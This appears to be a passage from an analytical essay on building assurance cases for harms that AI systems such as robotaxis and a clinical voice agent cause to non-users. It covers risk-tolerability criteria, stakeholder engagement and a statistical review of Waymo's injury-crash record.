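This order protects non-users better, because otherwise a rich company could pay to offset a harm it might have prevented. An author can use it inside the PRAISE justice argument. The company then could not offer pedestrians a new park in exchange for injuries that lower speeds would avoid.

The assurance case at the end of the framework is less helpful. It starts from the goals of safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data quality, integrity and protection. Many of the properties listed under these goals concern how the team built the system, such as whether it recorded where its data came from. A robotaxi company could produce good evidence on most of these properties and hardly mention taxi drivers. To prevent this, the case's author has to turn each serious finding from the impact assessment into a separate claim.

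### Who speaks for people who are absent

Both approaches depend on the affected groups or their representatives taking part, which is easier to arrange for taxi drivers than for passers-by. Leslie and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement: a project team can inform people, consult them, work with them as partners or give them power over decisions. They imagine a team that mails its plans to stakeholders, gives them a week to object and treats silence as approval. The letters would be evidence that the team had informed people, but very weak evidence that anyone had approved.

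A citizens' jury would be a better way to hear from pedestrians. It brings together 12 to 24 people who reflect an area's population to spend two to seven days on a clearly defined question. Almost everyone in a city is sometimes a pedestrian, so the organisers would not need to recruit from a special group. Leslie and colleagues warn that such a small jury may miss part of the range of public opinion, that its members can fall into groupthink, and that it needs an independent facilitator.

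Some people are harder to reach, such as tourists who will arrive after the service has started or children who will grow up with it. Someone else has to speak for them, and the author of the case should record who chose that representative and why. The author should also record the group's acceptance as an assumption, unless there is good reason to think the representative knows what the group would say.

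Reaching agreement is a separate problem. Porter and colleagues want the discussion to continue until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise, and they suggest that an independent person, such as an ethicist, should keep it from becoming a contest between powerful interests. The operator may still refuse to pay for anything, and the drivers may refuse any deal. Even if everyone signs, tired representatives may have accepted bad terms because they expected nothing better.

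The main claim concerns what people could *reasonably* reject, so their actual agreement is only evidence for it. The author should treat a refusal as a defeater, which means recording the objection and either changing the plan or explaining why the objection fails. Someone independent of the operator should judge that explanation, because the test gives non-users very little protection if the operator alone decides which objections are reasonable.

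### Evidence for harms without injuries

Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy and economic exclusion, and how much of each people should have to tolerate. Engineers have numerical criteria for the risk of death, but no settled equivalent for a driver's lost fares or a pedestrian's fear.

Lost fares are the easier of the two to study. A council could collect drivers' earnings, hours and licence renewals before the launch and for several years afterwards, and compare them with figures from a similar city without robotaxis. The main difficulty is starting early enough. Porter and colleagues warn that pre-deployment baselines may be scarce, and a company that first asks about earnings when drivers complain will have nothing reliable to compare them with.

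Fear is harder to assess. Researchers could survey people near the station before and after the launch, using an established anxiety questionnaire, but a street survey would miss anyone who had stopped going there, so they would also need to contact people at home and ask whether they had changed their routes. No survey could support the claim that the service causes no distress, but one might support a narrower claim, such as that the share of residents over 70 who avoid the station did not rise by more than an agreed amount in the first year.

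Broadening the idea of harm has a drawback. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word "safety", as applied to AI, has spread to less severe harms and to harms of an entirely different kind. Habli also helped design PRAISE, which includes many such harms, but the two positions are compatible because PRAISE calls its main property ethical acceptability and makes the author classify each harm by kind. Classifying harms helps a reviewer notice when a company has excellent crash data but almost no evidence about stress, a gap that the crash data could hide in a single verdict on "safety".

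### What happened when a team tried it

Real applications are rare. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page describes one, an evaluation of a telephone system called Dora. A related project, the Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*, uses a fairness pattern that covers bias, exclusion, discrimination and equitable impact.

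Dora is a voice agent that phones hospital patients for routine conversations, most often after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve National Health Service trusts in England had commissioned it when *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reported interim findings from four workshops. The patients who take the calls are users, but the system also affects patients who cannot take them, because they have a cognitive impairment or do not speak English, and trainee doctors who used to learn by making such calls.

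The team found that patients who cannot use Dora may benefit from the staff time it frees. In one cataract service, the average wait for a follow-up fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four. PRAISE requires this kind of separate benefit to non-users, but the average does not show that these particular patients waited less, or that Dora caused the whole improvement.

The findings on clinicians were more troubling. Dora might spare them repetitive work, or it might leave them with only the difficult cases and burn them out faster. Clinicians generally had no say in whether their hospital used it, yet they might be blamed if it went wrong. PRAISE leaves responsibility to a separate argument. This example suggests that the separation is awkward in practice, because being blamed was one of the main risks the clinicians faced.

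The evidence was also uneven. For patients and hospitals, Kaas and colleagues could cite studies of accuracy, patient satisfaction and cost. In one review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. The team considered the benefits to clinicians uncertain because they depended on what hospitals did with the time saved. It still concluded that no unfair combination of risk and benefit clearly arose, provided that its earlier analysis was right and the limits on autonomy were not excessive.

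That conclusion looks too generous by the pattern's own standard. If real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits, the uncertain benefits to clinicians should not count until someone has shown that they occur. Without them, clinicians may bear risk and gain nothing, which PRAISE forbids. The team suggested remedies, including clearer rules on responsibility and more professional training for clinicians, and the option of a human call for patients. A stricter version of the claim would have been conditional on some of these.

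The workshops did not test whether the affected groups could agree, because the participants were only the paper's authors and a few colleagues. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Patient representatives and frontline clinicians were due to join later. The workshops did show that the pattern can help a team notice a neglected group, since the participants noticed that they had examined the risks to clinicians less thoroughly than those to patients, hospitals and the company.

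Kaas and colleagues also found no common scale for comparing things as different as a patient's health and a clinician's professional skills. Health economists can express some benefits in money or years of healthy life, but a trainee's lost practice is hard to express in either. Two careful teams could therefore accept every entry in the tables and still disagree about whether the clinicians had a reasonable objection.

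## Setting the level of risk that non-users may bear

Besides listing every affected group, an assurance case must state how much risk each group may bear. Safety engineers mainly use four numerical tests: a ceiling on the risk to any one person, a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a limit on accidents that kill many people at once, and a comparison with whatever the system replaces. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has published criteria for the first three. It wrote them with nuclear plants and chemical works in mind, so applying its figures to a robotaxi relies on analogy.

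### A ceiling on the risk to one person

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable and seldom asks for further reductions. A risk between the two levels is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

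A ceiling on risk gives each person a claim to protection that does not depend on how many others benefit. HSE therefore applies it to a hypothetical person, such as whoever is most exposed, rather than to the population average. Suppose robotaxis kill five people a year in a city of a million. The average annual risk is 1 in 200,000, well under the ceiling. But if four of the five are among the city's 2,000 road workers, a road worker's annual risk is 1 in 500, which is too high even by the standard for employees.

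The risk to non-users also depends on the size of the fleet. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. A thousand such cars would cause about one death a century, and ten million would cause 100 a year, though each car is equally safe. As sales grow, an owner's risk from her own car stays the same, but a pedestrian's risk rises because she meets more of the cars. The assurance case therefore has to cover the pedestrian's risk from the whole fleet the company plans to run, not just from the pilot.

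There is no single agreed ceiling. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that starts from 1 in 10,000 and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how voluntary the activity is and how much the person benefits. The factor is 100 for mountain climbers, 1 for people driving cars, and 0.01 for people near a factory that brings them no benefit. A pedestrian who gains nothing from robotaxis would therefore have a ceiling of one in a million, a hundred times lower than HSE's. The gap is smaller in practice, because HSE expects operators to get well below its ceiling. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", since most British industries do much better, so a company that meets the 1 in 10,000 limit has shown little.

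### As low as reasonably practicable

Below the ceiling, British operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case, from 1949, concerned a road in a coal mine whose roof and sides the owner had not secured. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* distinguishes this test from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt the measure unless it can show that the money, time and trouble required are grossly disproportionate to the risk averted.

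For example, suppose a better night sensor would cost a robotaxi company £3 million and prevent two pedestrian deaths each year. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the yearly benefit would be £2 million and the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors take as a starting point that costs may reach twice the benefits when the risk to the public is low and ten times when it is high. Even at the lower factor, the company would have to spend up to £4 million a year, so it would have to buy the sensor. HSE disregards what a particular firm can afford, so a lack of money would not exempt the company.

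Most operators never compare risks and costs directly. They follow recognised good practice, which regulators, employers and unions have already agreed is enough. A new technology may have no such practice, so its developer has to make the comparison, with much less data than a mine owner has.

ALARP also covers only what the operator controls. HSE's example is a railway that raises its fares. Some passengers may switch to cars, which are more dangerous, but the railway does not have to count any resulting deaths, because it can't control or realistically predict people's choices. HSE thinks the government could properly consider them. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company could leave out the loss of safety for passengers it draws away from trains, which Koopman and Widen want to include.

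### Accidents that kill many people at once

A ceiling on individual risk does not distinguish between a thousand separate deaths and one disaster that kills a thousand people. Engineers show the difference with an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical site expects an accident with two deaths once in 100 years and another with 60 deaths once in 10,000 years. The curve starts at slightly over 1 in 100 per year, drops to 1 in 10,000 at three deaths, stays there up to 60, and then falls to zero.

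HSE regards the risk from a site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on the refineries and chemical works at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The site above is within this limit, since its curve shows a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year when N is 50.

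Other regulators set the limit as a line relating the number of deaths to how often accidents may happen. TU Delft gives the general form as C/n^α, the highest allowed yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths, where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the allowed frequency falls tenfold if α is 1 and a hundredfold if α is 2, as in the Dutch criterion for industrial sites.

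Suppose one activity kills one person every year, and another has one accident in a thousand years, which kills a thousand people. Both have an expected toll of one death a year. If HSE's 50-death point lies on a line with α equal to 1, the limit is 1 in 100 a year for one or more deaths and 1 in 100,000 a year for a thousand or more, so both activities exceed it by a factor of 100. Under the Dutch line, with C at 1 in 1,000, the first activity exceeds the limit by a factor of a thousand and the second by a factor of a million.

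HSE's published principles favour treating the disaster as worse, on the ground that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. However, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn internal document on major chemical hazards, assumed the neutral slope and preferred to count expected deaths, because research had questioned the extra weight for scale. A disaster can overwhelm a town's hospitals and destroy confidence in a whole industry, which is a reason to weigh it more heavily, but a family loses as much when the deaths are spread out.

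Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise average harm, using a measure of harm that includes whatever weight people give to large accidents. A hypothetical example supports them. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years has an expected toll of about one death in 80 years, yet it fails HSE's test. A site that stays exactly on the neutral line up to a thousand deaths passes, though its expected toll is six times higher.

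A robotaxi crash involves few people, whereas an accident at a chemical works can involve many. But every vehicle in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. In 2001, HSE did not have to decide whether 50 deaths in 50 streets on one afternoon count as a single event. In a case about non-users, it seems right to count them as one, because they have one cause and the company could have prevented them all at once.

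Engineers call the risk of many deaths in one accident "societal risk". The term is misleading here because it excludes diffuse societal effects such as lower wages or weaker public trust. A company that shows its societal risk is low in the engineering sense has therefore provided no evidence about those effects.

### Comparing the system with what it replaces

Most arguments about self-driving vehicles rest on positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen trace it to a German ethics commission, which held in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving. Under this standard, a developer doesn't have to defend an absolute level of risk but must choose which human drivers to compare the vehicle with, and that choice can change whether the vehicle meets the standard.

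Regulators have mostly compared automated vehicles with a careful and competent driver rather than an average one, who is sometimes drunk, tired or inexperienced. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that UN and EU rules call a risk unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Britain's Automated Vehicles Act aims for the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the country's roads to be safer with them than without them.

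Fatality rates depend on the car and the road as well as the driver. Koopman and Widen note that the fatality rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. A new robotaxi on quiet city streets should therefore easily beat the national average. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer fits automatic emergency braking, which makes the car much safer, and then adds a self-driving feature that makes it somewhat less safe. The car is still safer than the older cars on the road, and the manufacturer credits the self-driving feature with an improvement that came from the automatic braking.

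Deaths per mile can also mislead. If robotaxis are 20% safer per mile but so cheap that people travel 50% more miles, deaths rise by 20%. Passengers benefit from the extra journeys, but a pedestrian who never rides in one only gets more traffic, so a claim about risk to pedestrians should use deaths per head of population. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* also favors this measure in the long run.

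### When the total falls and pedestrians' risk rises

The hardest cases for a positive risk balance arise when the system moves risk from one group to another. For example, robotaxis might replace most human-driven cars in a region of five million people while everyone walks as much as before.

| | Deaths per year before | Deaths per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 40 | −50% |
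| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30% |

The system passes the net test comfortably. It stays below HSE's ceiling, at least on average, because a resident's yearly risk of dying as a pedestrian rises only from four to six in a million. An FN-curve shows nothing unusual if people die one or two at a time. Even HSE's guidance on transferred risk would not rule it out. When a safety measure shifts the same hazard from one group to another, such as a fan that clears fumes out of a workshop and into the street, HSE subtracts the added harm from the benefit. By that reasoning, the ten extra pedestrian deaths reduce the lives saved from 40 to 30, and the measure is still worthwhile.

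The argument for accepting this result is that 30 fewer people die each year. A regulator who refuses in order to protect ten pedestrians lets 40 occupants die, and their families could fairly ask why those deaths count for less. Most people both walk and ride in cars, so their total risk falls. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 for deploying the vehicles once they were even 10% safer than human drivers, because more people would die while waiting for a better machine.

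Opponents of the net test reply that the pedestrians did not choose the risk and do not get the ride. The argument about mixed roles fails for anyone who is nearly always on foot, such as a child or someone who can't afford the fare. Koopman describes a hypothetical city in which affluent passengers face no risk while the danger to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but the pedestrians would probably not agree to the change, and they would have a strong objection under the reasonable-rejection test in PRAISE. A 2020 report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen discuss, recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if total risk falls.

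A limit for each group is hard to apply because road users can be divided in so many ways. If analysts divide them finely enough, they will find a group whose deaths went up, perhaps cyclists over 70, and a rule against any increase would then block almost any change. Koopman's looser rule would forbid a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group. That helps, provided that whoever writes the assurance case specifies the groups and the size of increase that counts before the data come in. Otherwise a company can hide a rise in pedestrian deaths by combining pedestrians with vehicle occupants afterward, and a critic can search for a small group whose deaths rose by chance.

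One compromise is to give a pedestrian's death more weight than an occupant's. In the example, the robotaxis still have a net benefit until one pedestrian counts as much as four occupants, at which point the 40 lives saved and the ten lost cancel out. But nobody has a principled way to choose between a weight of three and a weight of five, and Koopman rejects the approach because it still lets one group's gains offset another's losses. He prefers a separate threshold for each concern, in line with the definition of safety he proposed with Widen.

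Separate thresholds seem the better starting point for an assurance case, mainly because the choice is rarely between deploying the robotaxis as they are and not deploying them at all. The company can lower speeds near crossings or retrain the software that detects pedestrians, and it has much less reason to try if occupants' gains can offset pedestrians' losses. But treating the pedestrian threshold as an absolute veto would be hard to defend if engineers had tried everything practicable and pedestrian deaths had risen from 20 to 21 while occupants' deaths fell by 40. A public authority could reasonably allow an exception in that case, but the company should not be able to grant one to itself.

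### Harms without an agreed unit

All of these tests count deaths, and even deaths are hard to add up. HSE found no agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, although it did double its monetary value for deaths from cancer. It often weighs injuries by how bad people think they are compared with dying. Few people would take seriously a survey's estimate of how many hours of being filmed in the street are as bad as a broken wrist, and the answer would depend on who was watching and why.

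Another method is to limit exposure, as regulators do with workplace chemicals. Scientists often cannot say how likely a given concentration of a substance is to make someone ill, so regulators limit its concentration in the air. In the system HSE described in 2001, one committee reviewed the science, another weighed the costs to industry, and both included representatives of employers and employees. A city could take the same approach to street footage. Nobody can calculate the chance that a robotaxi's cameras will harm a passer-by, but the city could require the company to delete identifiable footage within 72 hours unless there has been a crash. The assurance case could then claim that exposure stays within an agreed limit, but not that the risk to privacy is low, because nobody has measured that risk.

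Public trust lacks even a usable measure of exposure. HSE recognises loss of trust as a harm but handles it by political judgement. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of dying from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below HSE's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk. HSE took firm action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in danger. Britain also began to license adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The historic risk of death was low, but public consultation had shown that people wanted stricter control.

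HSE expects operators to act on such concerns only when regulations or guidance set out how. This is sensible because a company is a poor judge of whether the public ought to trust it. An assurance case for an AI product can record which public body considered the question, whom it consulted and what it decided. If no public body has considered it, the claim has no support, even if the crash figures are good.

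### Acceptable risk from general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have fewer numbers to work with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems and that newer safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. The definition of risk alone can change the answer. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so harm to a stranger counts only if avoiding it is one of the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51, which is clearly the better choice for non-users.

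Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act is different again from the engineers' societal risk. It means a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, sets no limit equivalent to HSE's 1 in 10,000. Developers who sign the code set and justify their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, and these must include tiers based on what a model can do.

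A capability is much easier to test than a yearly risk of death, but the test result cannot be compared with a ceiling on individual risk. Suppose a developer's upper tier covers models that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. To work out the risk to a member of the public, someone would have to estimate how many people would try, how many the safeguards would stop, and how many would have succeeded without the model. A developer can find that a model falls below the tier without making these estimates.

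Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative threshold of a one in ten million chance per year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This is a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for a single industrial site, if that limit is extended along the neutral line, and a hundred times looser than the Dutch limit. All three are limits on disasters, so the developer would have to set a separate limit for fabricated sexual pictures, starting by deciding how many a year it is prepared to defend.

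## Measuring harm to identifiable people: the robotaxi record

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can check whether the system stays within it. This is possible for robotaxis, at least for injuries. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes how far its vehicles drive and links its crash counts to reports that anyone can download. Its record is the most complete measurement so far of how an AI system affects people who are not using it.

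By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo counts 7 pedestrian crashes with an injury and estimates that human drivers would have had 93 in the same places. It counts 9 such crashes for cyclists, against an estimated 65 for human drivers, and 8 for motorcyclists, against an estimated 43.

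The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The study covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes for all three groups. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied. The record did not get worse as the fleet grew. By December 2025, Waymo had 5 pedestrian crashes against 66 expected, so the next six months added 2 against about 27.

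### How Waymo builds the comparison

The 7 comes from compulsory reports. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which a vehicle was driving itself at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. This rule, the Standing General Order, at first covered any physical contact, however slight, so the files include events such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

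NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. According to a 2026 NHTSA notice, companies now report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. They can leave out minor crashes with property damage below a threshold, which AAMVA, the association of American motor vehicle administrators, puts at $1,000. Waymo must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so the change should not affect the 7. But it removes from the reports many minor crashes that might reveal a new fault before somebody gets hurt.

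To get the 93, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the robotaxis operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, because the robotaxi figures cover only surface streets. They then correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they divide the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction the 93 falls to about 63, and the robotaxis' 7 is still 89% lower. The 32% is a national estimate for all injury crashes, though, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

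The researchers also adjust for where the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown needs a benchmark of 5. Waymo does this calculation with much smaller areas. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

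The benchmark matters because it varies far more between cities than Waymo's own crash rate. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark is 6.71 and 2.49, respectively. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ.

Both sides of the comparison count vehicles in crashes, not injured people. A crash that injures three pedestrians counts once, and it counts the same whether the injury is a bruise or a broken spine. The federal form records only the worst injury in each crash, so researchers cannot use it to count the people hurt. Waymo does report a combined figure for crashes that seriously injured or killed any road user, about 3 against 58 expected. It takes severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report has not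 arrived, so the 3 could rise.

### How certain the pedestrian figure is

With a count as small as 7, chance could easily have produced 5 or 10 instead. Statisticians usually model rare events like these with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given long-run average. The exact 95% interval for that average runs from about 2.8, where a count of 7 or more would have a 2.5% chance, to about 14.4, where a count of 7 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Relative to 93, these limits correspond to reductions of roughly 84% to 97%.

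The table gives the same calculation for the other two groups.

| Group | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction Waymo reports | 95% interval | Reduction without the 32% correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% | 89% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% | 80% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% | 73% |

These intervals treat the benchmark as a known number. Its random error is small because it comes from billions of miles of human driving, but it could still be wrong for other reasons, such as a poor choice of streets.

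### An independent check

The best outside test is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, the researchers read the report on each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than adding unreported crashes to the count for human drivers. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes, which involved several companies between 2021 and 2024, definitely or possibly met this standard.

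That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, so two methods with different weaknesses gave similar overall results. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

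The study gives much weaker support to claims about pedestrians and cyclists. It found only one pedestrian crash. That rate was 76% lower than the rate for human drivers, but the 95% interval ran from 97% lower to 69% higher. The three crashes with cyclists gave a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, with an even wider interval. Fifty million miles was too little driving to show whether the crash rate for either group differed from that of human drivers.

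The two pedestrian benchmarks also differ by a factor of about four. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 0.08 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark works out to 0.34. The 32% correction explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues averaged whole urban areas, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the places where its vehicles drive.

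By a rough calculation, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles at the IIHS rate. Waymo had 7, which is still clearly lower, but the reduction shrinks from 93% to about 69%. The expected number falls to about 14 each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo had 9 cyclist crashes and 8 motorcyclist crashes, and chance alone could explain these differences.

Waymo's local benchmark is fairer because a car downtown passes many more pedestrians than a car in a suburb. But the claim about non-users depends much more on the area weighting than the claim about crashes in general does. An author who uses the 93% figure in an assurance case should state the weighting as part of the argument and have an independent evaluator redo it, which is possible because Waymo has published human drivers' crashes and miles for each small area.

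### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. The simplest case is a fleet that has had no fatal crashes. If the true rate is *r* per mile, the probability of no fatal crashes in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without one.

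On the roads in the IIHS study, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it did better. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have had a one in three chance of having none.

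One fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which raises the required distance from 300 million miles to about 470 million. The crash counts even if a speeding driver ran into a stationary robotaxi, because Waymo's method includes crashes regardless of fault.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objected to the company's message that it was already saving lives. He estimated that Waymo, which then gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, might need 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 paid rides a week in California alone in September 2026, so the same distance would now take less than three years.

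More miles only partly solve the problem, because the software changes along the way. Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions, since splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Anyone writing an assurance case therefore has to argue that the current version is at least as safe as the ones that drove most of the miles. In a separate safety case, Waymo claims that each release is safe enough, and it uses the crash record to check that case after release.

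In the meantime, Waymo relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but they cannot reveal a kind that only a robotaxi would have.

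Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody knows the answer yet. That is fair for deaths, but too strong for injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

### Which human driver, and which car

Waymo compares its crash record with that of everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The record therefore cannot show how Waymo compares with a careful and competent driver, which is the comparison regulators want. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Instead, it tests its software in simulation against a model of such a driver.

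The reply is reasonable, but the reduction in pedestrian crashes would still be large. Even if drunk or distracted drivers caused half of the 93 crashes, the 7 would be 85% lower than the remainder. Koopman and Widen's "risk subsidy", in which a new car's other safety features make its automation look safer than it is, also seems to explain little of the difference. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

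Impact NYC used a different baseline, New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but significantly more crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the second finding wrong. Waymo's own figures support him. They show 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about one per 90 million miles. For the finding to be right, New York's taxi and for-hire drivers would need a lower rate than that, but the human benchmark in Waymo's cities is about one per 5 million miles.

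Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty and so have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in their sample. Waymo answers that it counts an injury to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys, which do not depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%. The objection hardly matters for claims about pedestrians, because an empty car can injure them as badly as a full one.

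Waymo's publicity calls for more caution than its data. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. That is true for serious injuries and for pedestrian crashes, but for injuries of any kind the human rate is less than six times Waymo's. A claim in an assurance case therefore has to specify which injuries and which group of people it covers.

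None of this answers people who object to the experiment itself. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes one who points out that a drug company cannot avoid clinical trial rules by arguing that cancer would have killed the patients anyway. The comparison fits pedestrians, who never agreed to take part. But the objection concerns who may permit the service and on what terms, so a regulator could accept it completely without doubting any of the crash figures.

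### What the count leaves out

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, because police records leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes some harm. If a robotaxi pulls out and a cyclist swerves to avoid it and hits a parked van, the cyclist's broken arm would not be among the 9.

The rule can also count a crash that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. An assurance case should keep the official count for comparison and separately list crashes without contact with the robotaxi. Companies report some of these because a robotaxi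 allegedly contributed. Both the count and the list will still omit a cyclist who never connects the fall with the robotaxi.

People in other cars are non-users too, but Waymo's counts do not separate them from its own passengers. This matters most for rear-end collisions, which account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes against 169 expected, a much smaller reduction than for other crash types. In the IIHS sample, the robotaxi was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Someone who drives into the back of a robotaxi is usually at fault, but an assurance case for non-users still has to consider whether the robotaxi braked unexpectedly.

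These figures leave out harms that involve no crash, such as the delays to fire crews in San Francisco, near misses in which a pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb unhurt, and effects on buses, trains and congestion.

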